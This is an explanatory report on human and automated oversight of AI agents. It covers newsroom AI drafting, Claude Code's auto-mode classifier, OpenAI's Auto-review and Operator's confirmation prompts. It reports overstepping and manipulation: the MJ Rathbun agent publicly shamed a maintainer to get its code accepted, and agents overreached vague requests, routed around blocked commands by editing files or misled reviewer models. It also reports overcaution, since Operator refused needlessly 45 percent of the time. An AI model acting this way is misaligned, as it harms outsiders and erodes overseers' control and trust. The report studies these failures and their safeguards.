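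For articles, AI usually drafts and a person checks. Cleveland.com and the *Plain Dealer*, which share an editor, hired an "AI rewrite specialist" to turn reporters' material into articles with a chatbot and then fact-check them. The editor hoped reporters would spend more time gathering information and less time typing, according to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026). EU law gives publishers another reason to keep a reviewer, because it exempts reviewed text from a labelling rule.

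McClatchy, the chain that owns the *Sacramento Bee*, has a tool that produces new stories from its reporters' existing work. The company tells journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts", according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026). This is a poor thing to tell a reviewer, since anyone who believes it has no reason to check. The Washington Times (2026) reported that more than 30 of the *Bee*'s journalists wrote to management in March 2026 to say they would withhold their bylines from these stories, in effect declining to take responsibility for the text.

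### Why earnings reports could go out unread

Tow Center's *For News Organizations* describes advice to check every automated story at first, then publish without review once the error rate is acceptable. The better argument for the AP's decision to publish its earnings stories without review is that their errors came from a small number of causes, so an editor who found a faulty rule in a template could correct it for every later story. Bloomberg's summaries would pass the error-rate test just as easily, but correcting a summary doesn't change the model that wrote it, which may make a similar mistake again.

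The AP could also learn more from testing. Its automated stories had the same structure each quarter, so months of checked stories were a good guide to the accuracy of the next few thousand, except in unusual cases such as a share split. A newsroom can measure how often a language model misstates an article, but that rate is of little help in predicting which article it will misstate next. The AP's template also limited the errors a story could contain. A story could badly misreport a share price, which might mislead investors, but it could not falsely report that a man had shot himself.

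Publishing summaries without review may eventually make sense. A better model will make fewer errors, and at some point editors may catch too few to justify the time they spend reviewing. To tell whether that point had come, a newsroom would have to compare a large random sample of summaries with the original articles.

The food bank could copy the AP for part of its newsletter. Software could use a template to publish the month's donations and the number of food parcels without approval, as long as someone had checked the records and the software held back any figure far outside the usual range. The officer should still read any story about a family that uses the food bank and check it against the interview notes.

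## Two unattended agents that wrote to and about strangers

The *Ars Technica* article with the invented quotations was about an agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, the same software as TomWikiAssist. In February 2026, the agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a programmer who had rejected its code. Three months earlier, agents in a project called AI Village had sent unsolicited emails to charities and journalists. In both cases, the people the agents attacked or emailed had no say in how much the agents could do alone.

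### The rejected code

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the programming language Python. He had found a small way to speed it up and described the fix in a "good first issue", a task that maintainers set aside for newcomers. MJ Rathbun, which had an account on the code-sharing site GitHub, submitted a change that replaced one function with a faster one in three places. The agent measured a 36 percent cut in running time.

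Shambaugh closed the submission, saying that the task was for human contributors. Matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new code contributions, which limits the burden on its volunteers. Shambaugh also said that writing up the task took longer than making the change would have. The extra time was meant to help a beginner learn, so it was wasted on an agent. The maintainers later decided that they would not have accepted the change from anyone, because the improvement was too fragile and depended too much on which machine ran the code.

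The agent's response took about two hours, as Rathbun recorded in *Two Hours of War* (2026), a log on its blog. The agent searched Shambaugh's history on GitHub and found at least seven accepted performance improvements. It treated one of these, a 25 percent speed-up, as proof of hypocrisy. It then published a post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of gatekeeping and linked to it in a comment under the rejected code. The link was broken, so the agent deleted the comment and posted one with a working link. The comment, which Willison (2026) quotes in *12th February 2026*, ended: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

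The agent soon published an apology but left the attack online. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where people had followed a direct link to its post. He spent hours that day writing a reply. In a March interview with Weiss (2026), *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh said that the post had not bothered him personally and that he did not consider it libellous, although his blog had called it defamatory. He worried more about what other readers would believe, and about people who would be less prepared for such an attack.

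### What the operator said

The agent's operator came forward anonymously after six days, in a statement that Shambaugh quotes. The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so it could not leak the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between AI models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. These precautions protected only the operator, and dividing the work between companies probably also made it harder for any of them to notice misuse.

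The agent had standing instructions to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. It scheduled its own reminders to look for new projects, check for mentions of its account and respond to comments. The operator found a blog more convenient to read than messages and told the agent to post frequently, which made its reports public.

When the agent mentioned a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the lines around it are denials, so the operator almost certainly left out a "not". After the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it, "you should act more professional".

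The operator never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh guesses that the operator was too interested in the experiment to stop it. Inattention can't be the whole explanation, because the operator had replied to the negative feedback. The operator's apology, quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, was conditional: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

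In a comment that Shambaugh reproduces, the agent wrote that an operator can do little to correct an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its prompt. This is wrong, because an operator can switch off the machine or revoke the agent's passwords. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the agent became inactive on GitHub.

### Whether a person ordered the attack

Some readers doubted that the agent had acted alone. Willison thought the post looked like something an OpenClaw agent might produce unprompted, but pointed out that an operator could easily prompt one to write it. 404 Media noted that a huge amount of human activity had recently been presented as AI behaviour on Moltbook, a social network supposedly for AI agents.

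Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a person posed as an agent. His main evidence is the account's activity on GitHub, which continued at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack appeared eight hours into this period. The agent also researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could have. Its style differed from that of the operator's statement, which had spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe.

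This is good evidence against a person posing as an agent, but much weaker evidence against a short instruction from the operator, because an agent told to retaliate would have worked just as fast, in the same style and for just as long. The evidence that the operator gave no such instruction is mostly the operator's own word and the lack of an obvious motive. Nobody had much reason to expect the post to go viral, and the agent apologised and attacked nobody else. Someone created a cryptocurrency named after the agent an hour or two after the story went viral, but Shambaugh suspects unconnected opportunists. It seems more likely than not that the agent acted alone, but only a full record of the operator's messages could settle the question.

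If it did act alone, its personality file may help explain why. OpenClaw agents read a "soul" file at the start of each session, and they can edit it. MJ Rathbun's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, push back and not stand down. The operator did not know when some of these lines had appeared. Shambaugh suspects that a person and an AI each wrote parts of the file, because it has spelling mistakes but other lines read like AI writing. The file contained no elaborate trick to bypass a model's safety training, and it included the rule "Don't be an asshole".

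Shambaugh argues that whether the operator ordered the attack makes little difference to the public, because targeted harassment is now easy and hard to trace either way. But it matters a lot when choosing safeguards. If the operator did not want the attack, an approval gate would probably have prevented it, provided the operator read the draft. An operator who had ordered the attack would have approved it, so the only effective safeguards would be ones the operator doesn't control, such as a model that refuses to write the post or a website that removes it. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude refuse such requests on their own websites. But anyone can run OpenClaw with a freely downloadable model, and then no company can enforce a refusal.

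### OpenClaw's default instructions

OpenClaw supplies default instruction files that an operator can change. Under one version of its working rules, an agent can read files and search the web freely but must ask before sending emails, tweets or public posts, or doing anything else that "leaves the machine". The *AGENTS.md template* is more permissive and lets the agent send any message or post the user asked for. The default soul file advises care with anything public and adds, "When in doubt, ask before acting externally."

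It is unclear which version of the working rules MJ Rathbun started with, but either would have been a weak safeguard. Under the permissive version, the operator's request for frequent blog posts could count as permission to publish. Under the stricter version, the agent should have asked, but the operator had repeatedly told it to handle comments without asking. An agent could reasonably take that to cover a blog post answering a comment.

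The soul file that the operator published contains no advice to ask before acting externally. It prohibits only being an asshole and leaking private information, and everything else is "fair game". If the original file had the default advice, either the operator or the agent could have deleted it. PegasusAI Studio's restriction on its agents' configuration files guards against such a deletion.

Even an intact instruction would have relied on the agent to stop itself, and MJ Rathbun's log records no doubts about the attack. A checkpoint in the publishing software would have held the post regardless of what was in the soul file.

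### AI Village's emails

The nonprofit Sage runs AI Village, where it gives a group of agents a goal and lets the public watch them pursue it. In November 2025, the agents sent about 300 emails to NGOs and journalists, most of which contained factual errors. In December, Sage gave the agents the open-ended goal of performing random acts of kindness, and they sent thank-you messages to well-known programmers.

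Rob Pike, a recipient who co-created the programming language Go, complained angrily in public, and other recipients objected that a machine's thanks were worthless and took up their time. Sage then changed the agents' prompt to discourage unsolicited emails. The original goal had set no limit on whom the agents could contact or how often. Thanking a stranger was a reasonable way to interpret that goal, so the agents could cause a nuisance without malfunctioning.

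Reports conflict on whether a person confirmed any of the emails before they went out. Sage's remedy was to change the prompt, which suggests that the agents usually sent the emails without confirmation. Staff who were confirming each message could have stopped the emails by refusing, and would have had less need for a new prompt. Someone may still have confirmed a few. If staff did approve the November emails, they did so with little effective checking, since most of the emails contained errors.

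On the ten-level scale, AI Village's agents were therefore probably at level 7. MJ Rathbun was at level 7 when it reported its actions on the blog, and at level 8 when the operator had to ask what it had been doing. However, a maintainer had to accept each of its code changes before it took effect. This was the only approval step, and it depended on volunteers who had never agreed to supervise the agent. When one of them rejected a change, the agent tried to shame him into changing his mind.

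ClueBot NG also works at level 7, but it can do little except undo edits on a site whose volunteers approved it. MJ Rathbun could publish anything about anyone. An agent's level of automation is therefore a poor guide to the risk to outsiders unless we also know what the agent can do and to whom.

### Measures short of approving every message

A posting delay would probably have done little to stop MJ Rathbun. Its operator, who replied "dont ask me", was unlikely to read a draft during a veto window, and left the attack online for days after hearing about the reaction. The agent apologised within about two days, but only after criticism that an unpublished draft would not have attracted.

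A delay would have been more useful to Sage, at least for the November emails, because errors were so common. If half the emails contained an error, a random sample of ten would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing no errors. Staff would still have had to check the claims against the facts.

A cap of 20 emails a month would have prevented about 280 of the 300 emails, but a programmer on the shorter list could still have received an unwanted thank-you. The cap would not have helped with MJ Rathbun, which needed only one post to do harm. A limit on subject matter would have suited that agent better. Its publishing software could, for example, have held any post that named a private individual while letting through reports on its code.

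An opt-in rule, under which an agent may contact only people or projects that have agreed to it, would probably have prevented both incidents. AI Village's agents would have had few strangers to email. MJ Rathbun would not have submitted code to Matplotlib, whose policy already excluded contributions without a human in the loop, so Shambaugh would have had nothing to reject. The rule would have to cover blog posts about people as well as messages to them, or an agent could still attack someone it was not allowed to contact. The food bank's newsletter meets this standard because subscribers signed up for it, but an agent that emailed local businesses to find new donors would not.

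The fourth measure is to require a named operator. The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, offers its projects sample rules under which an agent writes drafts and a named person posts or merges them. This is level 4 on the older scale. Somebody must put their name to the text, which gives them a reason to read it. The foundation advises projects to delete any rule they will not enforce, and this one would be hard to enforce against an agent that posts under an invented name.

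Shambaugh could only appeal in public for MJ Rathbun's operator to come forward, and wait. He told Weiss that the alternative was to subpoena GitHub for an email address and then subpoena the email provider, and that he might still not have reached a person. Shambaugh wants rules that identify AI agents, make their owners traceable and hold operators liable, and he wants platforms to be obliged to enforce them. Platforms could do some of this without publishing names by verifying a contact for each agent and forwarding complaints to that contact.

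Judging from these two cases, traceability seems more useful for stopping an agent that has already caused trouble than for preventing the first incident. Everyone knew that Sage ran AI Village. This did not prevent any of the emails, but people who objected could complain to Sage, which then changed the prompt. MJ Rathbun's owner was unknown, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects for days while Shambaugh asked the owner to get in touch. Liability might do more to prevent a first incident, because an operator who expected to pay for the damage would have a reason to choose a lower level of automation.

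### Experiments on people who did not agree to them

There is a reasonable case for running agents in the real world under observation. Companies test their models before release, but nobody can foresee every situation an agent will meet over weeks of unattended work. Sage's low-stakes experiment showed that agents with a worthy goal will send strangers false information. Although Shambaugh had more reason than most to want MJ Rathbun erased, he asked GitHub to preserve its account as a public record. He had not known of an agent attacking someone's reputation to get its code accepted before, and he regards the incident as a warning about what more capable agents could do.

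Willison objected that such experiments burden outsiders. He called AI Village's messages time-wasting spam and considered MJ Rathbun's conduct significantly worse, because it used a public attack to pressure someone into approving code. He asked people who run similar agents not to let them do this. His objection is stronger because an agent can write a message in seconds, while the recipient has to read it, work out whether a person sent it and decide whether to respond. Shambaugh told Weiss that the volume of poor contributions had already grown at least severalfold, mostly from people using AI tools rather than from agents acting alone.

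Researchers could avoid most of these problems and still run the experiments. Sage could have recruited volunteers to receive the emails, or redirected all outgoing mail to an inbox its staff read, and still counted the factual errors. It would have learned less about how unsuspecting people react, but researchers who want to study that normally need an ethics review first. MJ Rathbun's operator could have asked a few projects whether they wanted an agent's help, and could have kept and published a full log of messages and changes to the soul file. The experiment took up a great deal of Shambaugh's time and, without a full log, left open whether the agent had acted on its own.

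## Claude Code's approval prompts and the classifier that replaced them

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, works inside a programmer's project, where it edits files and runs shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. Most of these actions are harmless, but one command can publish private code or wipe a live database. MJ Rathbun's operator approved nothing in advance, but Claude Code originally waited for a person's approval, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale. During 2026 Anthropic handed most of the approvals to a second AI model, and it published figures on how well both the people and the model did the job.

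### The original prompts

By default, Claude Code could read files but needed explicit approval to edit them or run commands, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default but says that users couldn't start a large task and walk away, because the agent would soon stop to ask something.

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93 percent of prompts. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users rejected 39 percent of the plans that the agent presented before changing any files.

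Many people probably do approve commands without reading them, as Anthropic infers from the high approval rate, but the rate is weak evidence for this. Most commands are safe, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Rejecting a plan is also a milder act than refusing a command. The button is labelled "No, keep planning", and the user can then ask for changes, so someone who merely prefers a different approach has a reason to press it. Still, users may well think more about one plan than about fifty commands, because they see the plan once and it describes a choice in ordinary language, while commands appear all day and can be hard to read. Reviewing the plan can't catch a dangerous step that the agent improvises later, though.

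What people did to avoid the prompts is better evidence. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed anything run with Python or a similar language, which is nearly the same as allowing everything, since a Python script can delete files or send data anywhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts off. So without an automatic reviewer, many users would realistically have had no reviewer.

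### How experienced users supervise the agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, compared new users with experienced ones. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted more. They stopped the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work between a user's messages.)

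Anthropic suggests that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of safety. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17 percent of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

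In an independent dataset, Claude Code paused to ask questions less often than users interrupted it, the opposite of what Anthropic had found. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted in 4.5 percent of turns and pushed back afterwards, with corrections or reports of failure, in about 46 percent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent. The developers were volunteers and early adopters, which may explain some of the difference from Anthropic's finding.

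Most of the supervision in these logs came after the agent had finished a turn. That works for code still on the programmer's own machine, but not for irreversible actions such as emailing a customer. Anthropic estimates that such actions made up only 0.8 percent of the tool uses it sampled from other companies' software built on its models.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic released the replacement, called auto mode, in March 2026. It sorts actions before anything reviews them.

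- An allow-list lets through actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, along with narrow exceptions the user has written. Auto mode suspends the broad exceptions, such as "allow anything run with Python".
- Edits to files inside the project folder also go through. Programmers normally keep a history of every version of these files, so they can inspect the edits later and undo them.
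- Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks each action. This includes most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

The classifier works in two steps. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. It reasons through the same material at length, and then makes a final decision, only if the first answer is to block. This saves money because most actions pass at the first step.

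The classifier's default rules cover actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, sending internal data outside the organisation and turning off security logs. It also has to judge whether the user authorised the action. In an example from Anthropic, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete some of them, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Auto mode should block this because the request was vague and the deletion would be permanent.

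The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might bias it toward a bad decision, or the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could plant instructions. As a result, it lacks some relevant facts. If the agent cancels a job by its number, for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic accepted this limitation partly because the classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of overreaching actions when it received the omitted text.

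When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the approval prompts return and a person decides. Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, adds that users can write rules that force a prompt for particular commands. It also says that auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without clarifying questions, so users get fewer questions as well as fewer approval prompts.

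For the user, most commands have moved from level 5 to level 7, although a program must still approve the riskier ones.

### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic measured false stops on 10,000 real actions by agents its employees were using, and misses on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | First step alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions stopped | 8.5% | 0.4% |
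| Overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

The second step cuts the false stops from about 850 in 10,000 harmless actions to about 40, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. Part of this comes from a higher threshold for stopping actions, but the reasoning also seems to make the classifier somewhat better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones. The first step alone has a sensitivity (d′ in signal detection theory) of about 2.9, and the two steps together have about 3.6. If Anthropic had only raised the first step's threshold until it stopped 0.4 percent of harmless actions, that step would have caught about 59 percent of the overreaching ones instead of 83 percent. This estimate is rough because it assumes the same bell-shaped curves as before.

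In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For instance, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

The classifier missed about nine of only 52 overreaching actions, or 17 percent, so the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. All 52 came from cases where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which could also be harder for a classifier to spot.

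At the March false-stop rate of 0.4 percent, a session of 26 harmless actions would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one false stop. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, the payroll software company Gusto reports that about 10 percent of its sessions included a block. Anthropic calls this evidence that the classifier is useful, but false stops alone could account for the figure.

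### The study of 1,053 testers

Auto mode became the default for individual and small-team plans on 14 August 2026. By November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to a 12 November check in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Unattended automated runs and organisations with a special configuration for health data still start with manual approval.

Anthropic justified the change mainly with an experiment. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran, even if the tester approved it.

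The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6 percent), while auto mode blocked 937 (89 percent). Anthropic also reported that 800 commands were stopped only by auto mode and 6 only by a person. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
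| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. That is about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone, and it requires a person to answer every prompt.

The gain is smaller than one would expect from the two catch rates. Testers stopped about 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5 percent of the 116 it allowed. If the testers' mistakes were independent of auto mode's, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116 commands rather than 6. Some commands were apparently hard for both to catch, like the drafts that slip past the food bank's filter.

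Testers also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent once they had answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Research on vigilance and rare targets would predict the testers' decline.

### How far to trust the comparison

The experiment is strong evidence that people who face a long run of routine prompts are a poor safeguard, but the exact figures deserve more caution. Anthropic sells the product and gains when customers run it for longer, though it had the vendor record the approvals. The testers also had no project of their own to lose. A developer who sees a command that would delete a month of their work has more reason to stop and read, so 13.6 percent is probably too low for people at their normal jobs.

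Each tester saw one planted command, which was clearly dangerous. Real overreach is often harder to recognise because it looks like sensible problem-solving taken too far. Auto mode missed 11 percent of the planted commands, compared with 17 percent of real overreaching actions in March, but Anthropic had improved the classifier between the two measurements, which may explain part of the difference. The August article doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode stopped safe commands, so it is unclear how much of the testers' low score came from failing to recognise danger and how much from not looking.

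The study also had no group that saw only a few prompts, and none that knew dangerous commands might appear. It compares auto mode with habitual clicking and provides little evidence about careful review. In March, Anthropic had conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

Anthropic's second piece of evidence comes from real use in May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. A model graded the harm, and the data came only from customers who had agreed to share it.

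A bigger problem is that the comparison covers only flagged sessions, and the article doesn't give the share of all sessions that were flagged in each mode. If 1 in 100 manual sessions and 3 in 100 auto mode sessions were flagged, serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, reversing the comparison. Users also choose their mode, and Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes work by hand, so manual sessions may well contain more opportunities to damage something important. The comparison therefore can't establish whether the gap is real.

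In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) accepted that a classifier is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he pointed out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still have run, and he asked for more independent confirmation. Outside firms working with Anthropic also tested auto mode against deliberate attacks, and it stopped most but not all of them.

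### Independent tests with worse results

Two groups of researchers have tested auto mode on harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests with a clear purpose but unclear limits, such as a request to clean up files without saying exactly which ones. In response, the agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81 percent of the harmful ones.

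Over a third of the 253 actions never reached the classifier, because they were edits to files inside the project. When the usual command for a job was unavailable, the agent often got the same result by editing a file. A programmer could use version control to undo such an edit, but only after noticing it, and by then another program may have acted on the file.

Even among the 160 actions it received, the classifier stopped about 30 percent of the harmful ones and about 32 percent of the harmless ones, so on these requests it was no better than chance at telling them apart. This fits Anthropic's own finding that the classifier has trouble working out what a user has agreed to. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict the 17 percent from March, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. Everyday requests are usually clearer. But an agent most needs a check when a request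 is ambiguous, and the best remedy then would often be to ask the user.

In October, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked at a different weakness. A command's text may not reveal what the command will do. Programmers use "make clean" to delete temporary files, but a file in the project defines what it deletes. A reviewer who reads only the command can't tell whether it will remove temporary files or the entire source code.

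On 682 tasks in which a reasonable request could lead to harm, harm occurred in 14.8 percent with auto mode and 19.7 percent with no approval step. On 102 tasks with the harm hidden inside a tool, the figures were 62.7 and 71.6 percent. Wu and colleagues used models from other companies as both agent and classifier, so these results reflect auto mode's design more than the product people use. Ji and colleagues tested the product in its first weeks, before Anthropic added several rules and changed the classifier's model, so neither study gives a good estimate of today's error rate.

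Wu and colleagues then replaced the classifier with their own system, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and gives the reviewing model a short report of what changed. If the model rejects the changes, the system restores the copy to its earlier state. With the same models inside Claude Code, harm on the hidden-tool tasks fell from 62.7 to 6.9 percent.

The report also reduced false alarms. Each dangerous task had a harmless version with the same request and the same command. The reviewing model blocked 62 percent of the harmless versions without the report and only 1 percent with it. The report therefore reduced both missed dangers and false alarms, whereas a stricter threshold would have reduced misses but blocked more harmless commands. A person who sees only "make clean" in a prompt is missing the same information as the classifier, so some of the testers' misses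 in ordinary use may be due to the prompt.

A trial run works only if the system can undo it, so Wu and colleagues cut off the copy's network access, which rules out a trial run of sending an email. The nearest equivalent for the food bank would be to capture the finished email just before it is sent and show the reviewer that email and its real recipient list instead of the agent's description.

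### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, where it can edit certain folders and run local commands but has no network access. It has to ask for approval to do anything else. Auto-review sends those requests to a second agent instead of a person.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted someone. Auto-review approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. That is 3 interruptions instead of 720, in line with the roughly 200-fold reduction OpenAI reports overall.

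The sandbox handles nearly 93 percent of actions with fixed limits that no argument can change, leaving the rest to the reviewing agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation advises users who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox rather than make the reviewer more lenient. Internally, OpenAI also limits which websites Codex can reach and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, according to its *Running Codex safely*.

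The reviewer approved 99.1 percent of real requests that users had approved, and caught 90.3 percent of invented examples of overreach. OpenAI treats the 99.1 percent as a measure of convenience. It is an unreliable measure of correctness, because users who approve almost everything will have approved some bad requests. The 90.3 percent isn't comparable with auto mode's 83 percent, because Anthropic tested auto mode on real cases.

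The two companies made opposite choices about what evidence the reviewer sees. OpenAI's reviewer receives the agent's messages to the user and the results of its earlier actions, and can look up missing facts. That should help with questions such as where a job number came from, but it also means a misleading file or a persuasive agent could influence the decision. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect such a system ever to offer firm guarantees. The reviewer also doesn't check actions that stay inside the sandbox, a gap much like the one Ji and colleagues found in auto mode.

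### What people still review

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on, themselves. Although people in one study caught only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, the recommendation makes sense if the reviewer checks a handful of important actions and knows why each one matters, rather than answering prompts all day. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he turns off auto mode for such work and checks every step by hand. He weighs the time saved against "how catastrophic that would be" if the agent made a mistake.

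Other customers make an exception for messages to other people. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his own code but reads each comment the agent writes on a colleague's work before it is posted. Anthropic chose to feature these satisfied customers, so their praise for auto mode is weak evidence. Their exceptions are more informative because they had no reason to invent them.

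Those exceptions matter more now that auto mode has spread beyond programming. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. The company said it had used its earlier tests to strengthen auto mode across its products, but the published data covers only Claude Code. Much of auto mode's design relies on programmers usually being able to restore an old version of a file. Few other kinds of office work have such a complete record of earlier versions.

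The classifier also checks for specific problems, mainly actions that are destructive, leak information or go beyond the user's request. If the food bank's agent tried to send the donor list to an outside address, auto mode would probably block it. But if the officer asked the agent to send the newsletter and it contained the wrong donation total, the classifier would have no reason to stop it, because the action would be authorised, harmless to the computer and free of secrets. The officer would still need to require an approval prompt before sending and check the total against the records.

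## Personal assistants that send email and make purchases

A personal assistant uses its owner's email account and payment card, so many of its ordinary tasks end in an external action. These actions are often harder to undo than a coding agent's damage to a file, which programmers can usually restore. The companies that make personal assistants have to decide which actions the assistant takes freely, which it asks about first and which it refuses.

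### How Operator divided its actions

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser on its user's behalf. It worked from screenshots and moved a cursor, so it could use most websites that a person could. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) explains that the company sorted Operator's tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse that harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* adds that the agent handed control back to the user for entering passwords and card details, and did not record what the user typed.

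| What Operator did | Examples |
|---|---|
| Acted freely | Searching for shoes, going to the checkout page |
| Asked first | Completing a purchase, sending an email, deleting a calendar event |
| Handed control to the user | Entering a password or card details |
| Worked only while the user was present | Using an email site |
| Refused | Making a bank transaction, trading shares, deciding on a job application |

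In the fourth arrangement, which OpenAI called watch mode, the software paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. This ensured that the user was present, but not that they were paying attention, and the vigilance experiments give little reason to expect people to stay attentive while watching a browser fill in forms.

OpenAI deliberately made Operator cautious, and it also refused requests it should have accepted. In a standard test, it refused needlessly 45 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for GPT-4o, the company's main chat model at the time.

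### How often it asked, and what asking achieved

OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks in which it should have asked for confirmation. On average, it asked 92 percent of the time, so about one action in twelve went ahead without confirmation. The 92 percent figure doesn't count the times Operator asked for confirmation when it didn't need to.

The company also estimated how often the agent made mistakes without any safeguards. On 100 typical requests, it made 13 errors, 8 of which the user could have reversed within a few minutes. The other 5 were an email to the wrong person, two cases where the agent removed labels from many emails at once, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a food order with the wrong item. With a sample this small, the true rate of lasting mistakes could be anywhere from about 2 to 11 percent.

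OpenAI reported that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90 percent. That seems optimistic, because if Operator asked for confirmation 92 percent of the time, users would have had to stop about 98 percent of the mistakes they were asked about. The table shows what happens if they stop fewer, for someone who gives the agent ten tasks a week and would have 26 lasting mistakes a year without confirmations.

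| Mistakes the user stops when asked | Reduction in lasting mistakes | Lasting mistakes left per year |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 3 |
| 50% | 46% | 14 |
| 14% | 13% | 23 |

The bottom row uses roughly the rate at which hired testers stopped dangerous commands in Claude Code. Shoppers should do better, because they see fewer prompts and are spending their own money. They may still miss a lot, depending on what the prompt contains. In one of OpenAI's examples, the prompt to confirm an email includes the recipient's name, so the user has a fair chance of noticing if it's wrong. In another, the user reads that Operator has selected all the emails under a label and decides whether to delete them. To catch a mistake, the user has to look through the selected emails.

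Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, did no better on average. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that it asked for confirmation 91 percent of the time, and that flaws in the test made this figure too low. But it asked before every financial transaction in the tests and before 99.9 percent of high-stakes messages. These actions matter most, so the average understates the agent's reliability.

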